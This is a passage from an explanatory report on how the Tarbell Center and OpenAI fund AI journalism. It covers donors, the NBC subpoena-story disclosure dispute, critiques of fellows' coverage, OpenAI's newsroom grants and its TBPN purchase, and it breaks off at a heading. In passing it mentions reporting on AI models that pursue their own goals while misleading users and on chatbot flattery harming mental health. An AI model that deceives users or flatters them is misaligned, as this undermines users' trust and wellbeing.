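Another 2024 resident, Shakeel Hashim, stayed on to build *Transformer*. He had been a news editor at The Economist and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had co-founded a project that connected journalists with AI safety experts. His colleagues come mostly from conventional newsrooms. According to *Transformer*, its managing editor was technology editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and its opinion editor worked at the New York Times.

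*Transformer* writes for people who make decisions about AI in government and industry. It had about 6,000 subscribers in September 2025 and hoped to reach 40,000 the following year with a staff of five. Its audience is much smaller than TIME's or the Guardian's, but Tarbell pointed out that the New York Times, the Financial Times and Politico had cited *Transformer*.

*Transformer* differs from Tarbell's other programmes because Tarbell publishes it. Its policy gives it editorial independence from Tarbell and from donors, but Hashim both works on *Transformer* and sits on Tarbell's leadership team. His dual role need not distort any article, but it would make it awkward for *Transformer* to investigate Tarbell or a newsroom that Tarbell funds.

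*Transformer* also takes no advertising, and its staff may not own shares in companies they cover. Reporters must put criticism to its target before publication. *Transformer* requires disclosure of a reporter's romantic or financial ties to a subject and may bar the reporter from covering that company. The rule explicitly excludes friendships. Many outlets would do the same, since reporters make friends on their beat, but the AI safety movement is small and its members often know one another well.

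### Who paid until the end of 2025

The first large donation on record from Open Philanthropy dates from September 2023. It originally announced $575,000 for Training for Good, to cover the fellowship, the charity's general costs and a longer stay for a current fellow. A later version of the announcement, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, lists the amount as $999,000, with a note that Open Philanthropy updated it in February 2025. Both figures are for the same grant, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

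In both versions Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", and did not describe it as support for the press. Critics can fairly read that as what the donor hoped to get. The grant agreement for WNET's pension series also contained the donor's view of the problem, but WNET itself had signed it. Open Philanthropy's grant went to Training for Good, so a host newsroom could take a fellow without accepting Open Philanthropy's purpose, or perhaps without knowing it.

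The larger donations up to the end of 2025 were as follows.

| Donor | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $999,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $816,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2025 | $2,888,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 and 2025 | $1,303,000 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 2023 | $593,334 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $150,000 |

Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to him. His figure is the total in Manifund's grant database, excluding an $807,000 gift from September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that strengthen effective altruism, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

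These donations add up to about $6.75 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 70%. Much larger grants in 2026 raised its share of all income since 2022 to 89%, so Tarbell became more dependent on its main donor as it grew. The true total for the earlier years is somewhat higher, because the database omits several donors listed in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects. The guide names donors including the Casey & Family Foundation and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but gives no amounts. Unless those gifts were large, Tarbell still drew most of its income from people and funds that worry about catastrophic risk.

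### Did AI coverage need the money?

Tarbell's first argument for funding journalism is that AI is weakly regulated. Where the law requires little of frontier AI companies, the public has to rely on promises, such as companies' safety policies, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A reporter who knows those policies can check whether a company follows them. Tarbell also wanted reporters who would follow lobbying, technical research and Chinese policy, and who could recognise "warning shots", incidents that give early evidence of a larger danger. People benefit from this work even if they never subscribe, so a newsroom cannot recover its full value from readers.

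In *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a Tarbell employee argued more broadly that many people do not know how fast AI is developing or what it could mean for them, and that public debate falls far short of the subject's importance. It was a personal post that colleagues had not reviewed.

Older evidence suggests that companies led the news about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage by six British outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles centred on the industry's products, initiatives and announcements. That fits Tarbell's complaint that technology desks follow model releases and funding deals. But the study covers one country and predates ChatGPT by four years. Since then, political, business and education reporters, who have their own sources, have also begun to cover AI.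 The study therefore cannot establish what coverage was like when Tarbell made its appeal in 2025.

In its appeal, Tarbell explained why coverage would be thin but gave no count of AI reporters, investigations or articles. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long newsletter on AI, doubted that there was a shortage. In a November 2025 review, reproduced by Manifund, he wrote that technology reporting was increasing every day and that he never had trouble finding material. But he looks for AI news as a job and can use technical papers that most people would not open. His remark is also weaker evidence against a shortage of costly reporting than against a general shortage of AI news, since there can be many articles about new models and still very few investigations that take six months.

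Judgments of how thin the coverage is also depend on what people think it should contain. The Pulitzer Center, the nonprofit that Tarbell hoped to match in size, agrees that AI needs more scrutiny and has funded a good deal of it. In its *AI Accountability Network*, the Center reports supporting 35 fellows in 29 countries over four rounds. They have written about the environmental costs of data centres, governments' use of AI in welfare, and gig workers who unknowingly trained AI systems used for repression. In 2026 it added nine more fellows, each with up to $25,000. In its announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Center accuses Big Tech of capturing the media through grants and of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives".

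Tarbell's donors regard human extinction as a neglected danger, while the Pulitzer Center treats talk of it as a distraction promoted by the industry. Both can find gaps in news coverage, but they differ on which gaps matter. The Pulitzer Center is no more neutral a funder than Tarbell, and it now asks every fellow to plan how affected communities and policymakers will use the findings. Newsrooms have some choice when there are several such funders, but a single dominant one would have far more influence over which gaps get filled.

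### What donors and reviewers thought

Tarbell's supporters gave for different reasons. Hobbhahn, a researcher, praised its reporters' accuracy and said they often wrote better articles than their more experienced colleagues. Accurate reporting benefits readers whatever they think about AI risk. Hobbhahn's account is the best evidence in the appeal that the training works, but it is one person's experience and includes no count of errors.

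Nick Saraev, who gave $1,000, instead valued the project because it could make ordinary people understand AI safety. He had seen from his own YouTube reporting that publicly validating an idea such as misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, could raise concern about AI takeover. A critic of Tarbell could cite him as a very clear example of a donor who wants coverage to change opinion. But Saraev is a small donor, and his comment isn't evidence of what Tarbell asks of its reporters.

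Marcus Abramovitch gave $7,500 after talking with Crosson for an hour and a half. He thought Tarbell had done more than anyone else to improve AI coverage, but he worried that it wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he admitted that he had done few calculations. He also objected to how it raised money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match donations up to $200,000, and Abramovitch thought that such campaigns, and competing hard for money from outside Open Philanthropy, harmed the effective altruism community as a whole. But raising money from many donors helps a grantee stay independent, because it has less to fear from any one of them.

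Mowshowitz was unsure whether journalism about AI needed more investment, or whether people who wanted to do it needed fellowships. But he thought modest sums could help someone get started, and he knew of at least one person who had gone on to do good work. He would have been content to see Tarbell get considerably more. He rated its need for funding as high and his confidence as medium.

None of them had much information about cost. Nobody had worked out the useful figure, which would be the cost of each good story that would not otherwise have appeared. Tarbell was meanwhile asking for $6.4 million to expand in 2026. The plan included $500,000 for a first trial of institutional grants to newsrooms, specialist sections and new outlets. In October 2026 it pledged $10 million, twenty times the amount planned for the trial.

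## Late 2025: the dispute over who paid for a story about OpenAI

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal demands to nonprofits that had criticised it. Tarbell was paying the reporter's salary through a fellowship, and one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding, and NBC added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

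The complaint became public on December 7, when Semafor's media editor reported it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, described the fellowship as a new front in the fight between accelerationists and people who want limits on AI. He refers to NBC's "October article" but also writes that NBC broke the news "last month", which would be November. Futurism also dates the NBC report to October.

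The dispute often conflated the story's accuracy, NBC's initial failure to disclose the link, and the effect of Tarbell's fellowships on AI coverage as a whole. A story can be accurate and still lack a disclosure it needed, and neither fact is much evidence of what the other fellows wrote.

### The accuracy of the story

The legal demands were subpoenas, which order people to hand over documents or give evidence. OpenAI served them in its court fight with Elon Musk over whether the company had acted like a for-profit despite its nonprofit status. NBC found that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received them, according to Futurism.

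Tyler Johnston, one of the recipients and the founder of an advocacy group called The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. Nathan Calvin, another recipient, is a lawyer at Encode, a group with three full-time employees that had campaigned for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. The Decoder reported that Calvin said a sheriff had come to his home with a subpoena for his communications about SB 53 with state lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees.

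Other outlets besides NBC reported the subpoenas. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* credits the San Francisco Standard, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy treats them as fact. OpenAI did not deny them. According to a summary by fundsforNGOs, it called them standard legal procedure, meant to clarify possible conflicts of interest.

The disagreement is about OpenAI's motive. Calvin believes OpenAI used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them all. OpenAI's lawyers may instead have believed that Musk was paying some of the critics, which would have been relevant to the case. According to the Washington Examiner, NBC's story covered the accusation that OpenAI was trying to silence its opponents. An article can report that accusation accurately whichever explanation is right.

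OpenAI's conduct is further evidence that the basic facts were sound. Tani writes that the company was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting. A factual error would have given OpenAI a much stronger complaint. In both the lawsuit and the complaint to NBC, OpenAI asked who paid its critics, which can be a fair question despite the company's anger.

### The missing disclosure

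The financial link was small and indirect. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), the page announcing the grant, says the money was for Tarbell's reporting grants, to support established journalists covering "current & future harms from AI". It was not for the fellowship. The $150,000 grant was only about 2% of the larger donations Tarbell had received by the end of 2025. The fellow's salary almost certainly came from other donors, although a gift for one programme can free money for another.

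NBC should still have disclosed the link when it first published the story. OpenAI was accused of trying to silence opponents including the Future of Life Institute, so the institute had a stake in the story. Readers can decide that a small, indirect gift doesn't matter, but only if they know about it. *Transformer*'s own policy would have required disclosure. The information was also available, since Tarbell publicly listed the institute as a donor of between $100,000 and $1 million.

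NBC added the note only after OpenAI complained and didn't draw attention to it, which made an ordinary oversight look more like concealment. Nobody has produced evidence that NBC or the reporter hid the link on purpose.

Tarbell's firewall may make this kind of mistake more likely. Tarbell knows who its donors are, but it does not direct its fellows' stories, so it may not learn that a donor appears in one until it is published. The host newsroom knows what is in the story but may not have studied the donor list. Report for America, which places reporters in American newsrooms, divides duties similarly in its *Fundraising Guidelines*. The hosts have full control over content, the donors have none, and the programme promises to be open about its donors. Under either arrangement, an editor at the host newsroom still has to check the names in a story against the donor list.

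A check of that kind would miss the more important donor in this case. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was still called that October, was by far Tarbell's largest donor, and Tani describes it as having ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Some readers of a critical story about OpenAI would want to know that even if the story never mentioned Open Philanthropy. A newsroom could inform them by naming Tarbell and its largest donor under every fellow's article, so that editors wouldn't have to spot each conflict. The drawback for the newsroom is that this might make some readers distrust accurate reporting.

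### The *Washington Examiner*'s review

Besides the NBC story, the *Examiner* reviewed the articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It said that many of the fellows' angles were popular with AI safety advocates in the effective altruism movement.

Its examples include fellows' articles about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, risks to sensitive data, deepfakes, misinformation, cheating with AI, bigotry in AI models, damage to the historical record, and the electricity that data centres use. Fellows had also written about models that pursue their own goals while misleading users.

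Only the last of these concerns is distinctive to the AI safety movement. Bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres also worry people who, like the Pulitzer Center, think talk of extinction is a distraction. The list shows that the fellows often wrote about harms from AI, but several kinds of critic could equally have chosen those topics.

The *Examiner* acknowledged that a handful of the fellows' stories were positive, but said the same fellows often wrote negative ones too. It cited the fellow at the *South China Morning Post*, who reported in October on a Chinese company that said AI had made its research more efficient, and a few days later on a study that found flattery by AI models could harm mental health.

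The *Examiner* also noted that negative headlines attract more readers. It gave this as a reason to discount the fellows' positive stories, but the point also weakens the case against Tarbell. If bad news about AI draws an audience, newsrooms have a commercial reason to publish it no matter who pays the reporter.

The review gives no total number of articles, no share for each subject and no account of how its reporters sorted the stories. Most importantly, it does not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. If half of a fellow's stories were about harms from AI, that would suggest a slant only if those other reporters devoted a much smaller share of their stories to harms.

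The *Examiner* made a better point about money. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, reportedly for budget reasons, about a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow. A newsroom cutting staff can keep a reporter whose salary someone else pays. The fellow did not necessarily displace anyone, since NBC could not have spent Tarbell's money on another reporter. But AI coverage still gained relative to subjects without a donor, and no firewall prevents that.

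### A comparison that would test the charge

A proper test could start by comparing the fellows' articles with their colleagues'. Researchers would collect everything the host newsroom published about AI during a placement and remove the bylines. Coders who did not know which articles were by fellows would then record each article's subject, the people it quoted, the space it gave to the company's reply, any remedy it favoured and any later correction. If the fellows' articles were similar to their colleagues', the newsroom's own editorial preferences would be the most likely explanation for what the *Examiner* noticed.

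If the researchers found a difference, they would need to do more work to explain it. A fellow might have been writing about AI risk for years before applying, which the researchers could check by coding the fellow's earlier articles in the same way. Editors might also assign stories about AI safety to the fellow because the fellow has been trained to understand them.

Comparing Tarbell's fellows with candidates who passed its tests and interview but did not get a place at a newsroom could help separate these explanations. The two groups have similar backgrounds and interests, but only the fellows take the course and receive the salary. If both groups wrote similar articles before the fellowship and different ones afterwards, the fellowship probably made the difference, though working at a large newsroom could account for some of it. If their articles never diverged, Tarbell's influence would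 come mainly from whom it picks.

The researchers would also have to count the whole newsroom's stories on AI safety before, during and after the placement, in case the fellow only wrote what colleagues would otherwise have written. Each year's fellows are few and spread across many outlets, so a study of one year could detect only a large effect. Combining several years would make it possible to detect smaller effects.

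Nobody has published a study like this. The *Examiner*'s review is therefore a reason to look into the charge, but it can't show that Tarbell's money changed what the fellows wrote.

### Horizon and *The Argument*

Critics saw the fellowship as part of a pattern. According to Tani, Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", was funding fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. The *Examiner* had reported that Horizon's fellows in think tanks and government offices sometimes worked on policies that affected effective altruists' goals. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, an article in the newsletter amuse on X that is hostile to both programmes, calls Horizon the "structural twin" of Tarbell. In each programme, donors pay for a specialist while the host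 supervises the work. Open Philanthropy also provided $1 million for *The Argument*, an opinion outlet. A senator might then hear similar warnings about AI from an aide, a news report and a columnist, and take them for independent opinions when one donor had helped to pay for all three.

That is a serious concern about concentrated money, but the three cases are not alike. *The Argument* openly says that it aims to persuade its readers, whereas NBC offers news. *The Argument* also raised its money, about $4 million, from several investors, including Open Philanthropy, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind WNET's pension series, according to Semafor's *The left gets a new publication*. A Senate aide helps an elected politician pursue an agenda, and much of the work is confidential. A reporter's work is public, and the companies it concerns can challenge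 it, as OpenAI did. The comparison shows that Open Philanthropy supported people in several places where they could affect the debate on AI, but not that they all argued for the same thing.

### What each side said

Accelerationists and their allies told Tani that newsrooms were favouring one ideology in return for free labour. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, another hostile newsletter article, stresses that Tarbell picks the reporters itself. This is a stronger objection than the claim that donors dictate stories, for which there is no evidence, because donors could influence coverage simply by funding an organisation that chooses, trains and pays the reporters.

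If investors who oppose AI regulation funded a nonprofit that trained reporters and placed them on NBC's AI desk, with the same firewall, many people who are comfortable with Tarbell would probably object. They could argue that the investors would profit from lighter regulation, while a charitable foundation would gain nothing from stricter rules. That is a real difference, though Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic make it less clear-cut.

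Crosson said in Tarbell's defence that it never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". He also accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting because it would not address the findings. He said that OpenAI and other AI companies were becoming some of the most powerful organisations in the world, and that journalists should investigate them. He had a good case on the NBC story itself, since OpenAI had not publicly disputed the facts and declined to comment to Semafor. But he did not address the late disclosure, and a promise not to interfere with fellows after they start work doesn't answer objections to how Tarbell selects and trains them.

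Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said the organisation had no part in coverage decisions. She described its belief that AI has enormous potential but could pose unprecedented risks as a "common-sense view" that leaders across the political spectrum share. Many accelerationists might agree with a statement that general. But they disagree with Coefficient Giving about how large the risks are and how much governments should do about them, so the donor does have a side on questions that reporters have to cover.

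People at the host newsrooms mostly defended the arrangement anonymously. Those familiar with it at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows. A media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have been examining itself. These people were better placed than outsiders to notice interference, but they worked for companies that had received free reporters, and anonymous statements are hard for readers to weigh.

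Tani took a position between the two camps. He wrote that fellows had produced interesting work and real scoops, some of it positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is useful evidence of the fellows' independence, because a reporter trying to please Open Philanthropy might have been gentler with that company. Tani also thought OpenAI deserved tough scrutiny. But he advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological view of such a big story, when trust in the media was at a record low.

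His argument, like PBS's perception test, concerns what readers may reasonably suspect, so it doesn't depend on finding any slant. Tani saw the fellowship as one of several signs that poorer newsrooms were relaxing their old rules. Another was that media companies take a cut when readers buy the products they recommend. He had also asked an expert on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert, who had ties to one of the organisations involved, declined to comment.

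Tani disclosed that Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks, without publishing any of the fellow's work. He did not say why. The episode may have made Semafor more sceptical of the programme, but the fellow and the newsroom could equally have been a poor match.

*How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026), an article mainly about OpenAI's own gifts to newsrooms, contains an argument against Tani's advice. Richard Tofel, who formerly ran the business side of ProPublica, has long resisted calls to vet donors by their politics. He argues that a newsroom that bans some donors invites doubts about whether it can cover them fairly, and may seem to endorse the donors it accepts. He would have taken money from the Koch family, major donors to conservative causes. His reasoning works best for money that a newsroom spends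 on reporters it finds itself, because a newsroom that takes a fellow also relies on Tarbell's judgement of who understands AI.

Newsrooms still worked with the Tarbell Center after the dispute. By October 2026, the center listed CBS News, USA Today, CNBC, Fortune and the San Francisco Standard among its partners.

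## 2024 to September 2026: AI companies give money to newsrooms

OpenAI had already been giving money to American news organisations for more than two years when it complained to NBC about who was paying one of the network's reporters. Most of OpenAI's money helped newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell pays them to report on it.

### The American Journalism Project

The American Journalism Project funds nonprofit local newsrooms with money from donors. In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised it $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in product credits, according to OpenAI's *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news*. Such credits cover the cost of running a company's AI models. The cash went into a studio that coaches newsrooms in using AI and gives them grants for experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a "valuable feedback loop", so the company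 also expected to learn from the newsrooms.

By July 2026 the project had made direct grants to 31 newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI then added another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years. The studio will use some of the new money to build tools that many newsrooms can share, starting with one for communicating with donors.

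The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) describes some practical results. One newsroom developed a way to translate articles with AI and human review. Another used the method for its first English-language newsletter, and a third used it to publish urgent information in several languages during the Los Angeles fires. Four newsrooms that used AI in their fundraising saw end-of-year donations rise by 30%. The project gives no figure for similar newsrooms that raised money without AI, so it is hard to know how much of the increase was due to AI.

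### The Lenfest fellowships

The Lenfest Institute for Journalism, a nonprofit that owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, started a fellowship programme in October 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft each gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits (OpenAI, 2024). The cash lets newsrooms hire an AI specialist for two years. Five news organisations joined at the start, five more joined in May 2025, and the total has since reached 11.

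Much of the work concerns the business side or the archives. The Seattle Times planned to use AI to help sell advertising. ProPublica wanted a system to sort tips from the public and send them to the right journalists without exposing the senders, according to the Lenfest Institute (2025). A fellow at the Inquirer built a chatbot that searches the newspaper's archive, and two other newsrooms adapted it.

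Lenfest ran the application process, with help from a consultancy and a company that sells AI tools to journalists. OpenAI also pays publishers for access to their articles through licensing deals, but Nieman Lab reported that the Lenfest programme would not give OpenAI direct access to archives.

In September 2026 OpenAI promised Lenfest another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not decided whether to renew its support after 2027. Lenfest has encouraged all 11 newsrooms to apply again but expects to readmit no more than half. The rest will have to find another way to pay their specialist or do without one. Lenfest also says it won't fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing.

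### The People-First AI Fund

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board has the highest authority over the company, gives money to newsrooms through a separate fund for community groups, the People-First AI Fund. It launched the fund in September 2025 with $50 million and gave $40.5 million of that to 208 organisations in December. The remaining $9.5 million included a grant for Lenfest to train local journalists in AI with Axios and other partners, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

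The foundation gave a second $50 million to 163 nonprofits on October 1, 2026. Local journalism was one of three priorities, alongside the arts and services such as legal aid. The recipients include the newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat and the American Journalism Project, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

Most recipients can spend the money as they choose. Applicants must show a genuine interest in exploring AI, but they need not use OpenAI's products, and the OpenAI Foundation promises in *Committing to communities* (2026) that their choice of provider won't affect the decision. A newsroom could spend its grant on a reporter who investigates OpenAI, but it would have to ask OpenAI's board for more money. Outside advisers reviewed the first round of applications, but the board made the final decisions, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards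 $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

### Two kinds of conflict

A newsroom that takes money to use AI may come to depend on the donor as a supplier. Suppose a newspaper builds its archive search on OpenAI's models while the credits last. When they run out, it must pay OpenAI or rebuild the search with another company's models. Its editors have to decide how hard to pursue a story about OpenAI, and its owners may be considering a lawsuit over OpenAI's use of their articles, as the New York Times and other newspapers have filed. The newspaper's managers can see that angering a supplier could cause problems, even if OpenAI never contacts them.

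The credits are still useful. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about 5 cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. Abu-Fadel writes that the Inquirer's technology chief told Nieman Lab he would much rather use credits for such work than pay for it. Credits make it cheap for a newsroom to try things it would otherwise put off, and they also get its staff used to one company's products.

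Money for reporting on AI affects the news more directly, because it increases coverage of a subject the donor has views on. But the donor may have no product to sell. Tarbell doesn't make AI models, so it wouldn't lose customers over a hostile article, whereas OpenAI has an ordinary commercial interest in what the press writes about it.

Newsrooms can also more easily separate money for using AI from their coverage of it. A newspaper can keep an engineer who works on advertising sales away from the reporter who covers OpenAI, but it can't separate a Tarbell grant from coverage of AI, because the grant pays for that coverage. Even with money for using AI, the separation can be less clear in practice. ProPublica expected its fellow to help journalists with investigations as well as with sorting tips.

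AI companies sometimes pay for news on subjects other than AI. Google and Microsoft are among the donors to a fund that gives 200 local newsrooms election coverage from the Associated Press, according to Editor and Publisher's *AP Fund for Journalism expands election resources to 200 local newsrooms nationwide* (2026). OpenAI helped Axios start local editions in cities including Pittsburgh and Kansas City, under an agreement that also gives OpenAI access to part of Axios's archive. This money can create a conflict of interest even when it doesn't pay for AI coverage, because the newsroom may also have to report on its funder. Axios disclosed its agreement at the end of its article on OpenAI's renewed gift to the American Journalism Project.

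### Tofel's warning

Nine days after Tarbell announced its fund, Richard Tofel published his essay on OpenAI's gifts to American newsrooms. He put them at $25 million in cash over the last few years, making OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. The figure covers the People-First AI Fund and the grants through the American Journalism Project and Lenfest, but leaves out several large one-off gifts. Tofel wrote that Microsoft and Google had given far less and that Anthropic had not yet contributed.

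Tofel doesn't break the figure down. OpenAI has announced cash commitments totaling $17.5 million to the American Journalism Project and Lenfest. If he counted those in full, about $7.5 million came from the People-First AI Fund. The fund's share would be larger if he counted only money newsrooms have already received.

He did not tell newsrooms to refuse the money. He opposes political tests for donors and sees no sense in turning down corporations, since almost all large donors got their wealth from one. He also wants newsrooms to be more adventurous with AI. But he thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees its gifts as marketing and public relations, which may help it win customers and perhaps weaken support for regulation and taxes he considers urgent. He expects the money to stop eventually, as much of Facebook's and Google's did, and advises newsrooms to leave it out of their long-term plans.

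Tofel advises newsrooms that make a tool with OpenAI's money to name OpenAI to their readers, not just Lenfest. He also says every recipient should put a comparable effort into holding AI companies to account. He trusts editors to stay independent and does not name any recipient that has gone easy on OpenAI, but he worries that larger gifts make it more tempting to do so. He disclosed that the American Journalism Project and Lenfest are occasional consulting clients of his, which gives him some reason to be gentle with them and makes his criticism of their donor more credible.

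Tofel is much less worried about gifts from individuals who got rich from AI, because there will probably be many such donors, with different motives. This offers little reassurance about Tarbell, which gets most of its money from a single grantmaker. But Tarbell funds the kind of accountability reporting that he wants newsrooms to do more of. A newspaper could take an engineer from OpenAI's programme and a reporter from Tarbell's, but it would then have to disclose two funders, and their influences might not cancel out.

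### What OpenAI and the recipients say

Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's work on intellectual property and content, had already told Axios in July 2026 that the partnerships served the company's mission and were not a commercial necessity. He said OpenAI was committed to them because they show "that the technology can benefit society". This is compatible with much of what Tofel suspects, because a company that wants the public to see its technology as beneficial can sincerely support local news and still gain from the publicity.

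Ben Werdmuller, who ran technology at ProPublica when it joined the Lenfest programme, has no regrets. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) explained that he hired two fellows, learned a great deal from the other newsrooms, and never felt he had to give up the extremely careful approach ProPublica needed. He has since left and describes himself as far from an AI enthusiast, so he had less reason than most to flatter the funder. But he was writing about how ProPublica used the technology, and only its reporters and editors could say whether the money affected how they covered OpenAI.

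### OpenAI buys a talk show

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a media company that streams a three-hour live talk show about technology every weekday. Bloomberg and Axios reported the purchase. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Media Expansion* cites a Financial Times report that put it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $100 million would be four times Tofel's estimate for all those newsrooms.

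The hosts, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, come from start-ups, not journalism. Their show has only about 74,000 YouTube subscribers, but many of its viewers are founders, investors and executives. Altman is a fan and invested in Coogan's first company, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the purchase agreement protected this. Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company, as Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported. But TBPN now reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and its staff also help OpenAI with communications and marketing. TBPN also planned, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, to wind down its advertising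 business, which would leave it more dependent on OpenAI.

TBPN's hosts risk more by criticising OpenAI than a grant-funded newsroom risks by criticising its donor. OpenAI employs the hosts and could close their show, while the newsroom would at worst lose its next grant. The historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that outlets like TBPN advance their owners' goals, but that audiences may take a show less seriously if it looks like public relations. That risk gives OpenAI some reason to keep its promise.

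It will be hard to tell from the programme whether it does. TBPN was friendly to the technology industry long before the sale, so friendly interviews with OpenAI's executives would prove little. How the hosts treat OpenAI's rivals and handle bad news about OpenAI that other outlets report would be better evidence.

### The sums compared

The table leaves out the price of TBPN, because that money went to buy a company and did not support a newsroom's work.

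| Funder | Recipient | Cash | Credits | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million | up to $5 million | Trying out AI in local newsrooms | From 2023 |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million | $3 million | Shared AI tools and further experiments | Two years from July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | AI specialists in newsrooms | Two-year pilot from October 2024 |
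| Microsoft | Lenfest Institute | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | The same programme | Two-year pilot from October 2024 |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute | $5 million | $5 million | Next round of the programme | Announced September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Community nonprofits, including newsrooms | Part of $100 million | None announced | Mostly unrestricted, for groups interested in AI | 2025 and 2026 |
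| Tarbell Center | Newsrooms and media ventures | At least $10 million | None announced | Reporting on AI | By the end of 2027 |

Adding the cash and credits columns would be misleading, because a newsroom can pay a reporter with cash, while credits are worth their face value only if it would have bought the same services anyway. The credits probably also cost OpenAI less than their list price.

The People-First AI Fund's $100 million is not comparable with the other sums either, because the fund also supports dance companies, legal aid offices and health charities. Tofel's $25 million overlaps with several rows, so it can't be added to them. Some of the money given to the American Journalism Project pays for its own studio instead of going to newsrooms. Tarbell's $10 million is a pledge, and Tarbell had not yet handed out most of it when it announced the fund.

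OpenAI has committed $10 million in cash to the American Journalism Project over about five years, while Tarbell plans to give away at least that much in 15 months.

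## October 2026: what the fund offers and how it limits donor influence

Tarbell's new fund makes institutional grants, which go to newsrooms, series and media ventures instead of individual journalists. Applications for the current round close on December 11, 2026, Roush reported. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, according to Abu-Fadel, but Tarbell may give several million dollars to selected projects.

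Most fellows in Tarbell's 2027 round will earn between $75,000 and $120,000. A $50,000 grant would pay one reporter on the lowest of those salaries for eight months. A $500,000 grant would pay four reporters $120,000 each for a year and leave $20,000 for editing, travel, lawyers and everything else. An ordinary grant can therefore pay for a series or start a small team, but the outlet will soon need other money to keep the team going.

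### How many newsrooms $10 million can reach

The first two grants total $730,000. An NPR reporting team received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new show made with NPR, received $480,000. If Tarbell gives away exactly $10 million, $9.27 million remains. The table shows how many more grants that money would fund, and how many if Tarbell first spent $3 million on one project.

| Size of each remaining grant | Number of grants | Number after one $3 million grant |
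|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 185 | 125 |
| $365,000 (average of the first two) | 25 | 17 |
| $500,000 | 18 | 12 |

Tarbell has promised "at least" $10 million, so the fund could end up larger. But if the first two grants are typical, it will reach a few dozen newsrooms at most, and one very large grant would use as much money as about eight average ones.

A very large grant has an advantage for editorial independence. Three million dollars would pay five reporters $120,000 each for five years, and reporters with that much security have less reason to worry about what the funder thinks of their current stories. Smaller grants support more newsrooms with different outlooks, but each newsroom has to think about renewal sooner.

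### The $400,000 Tarbell gave before

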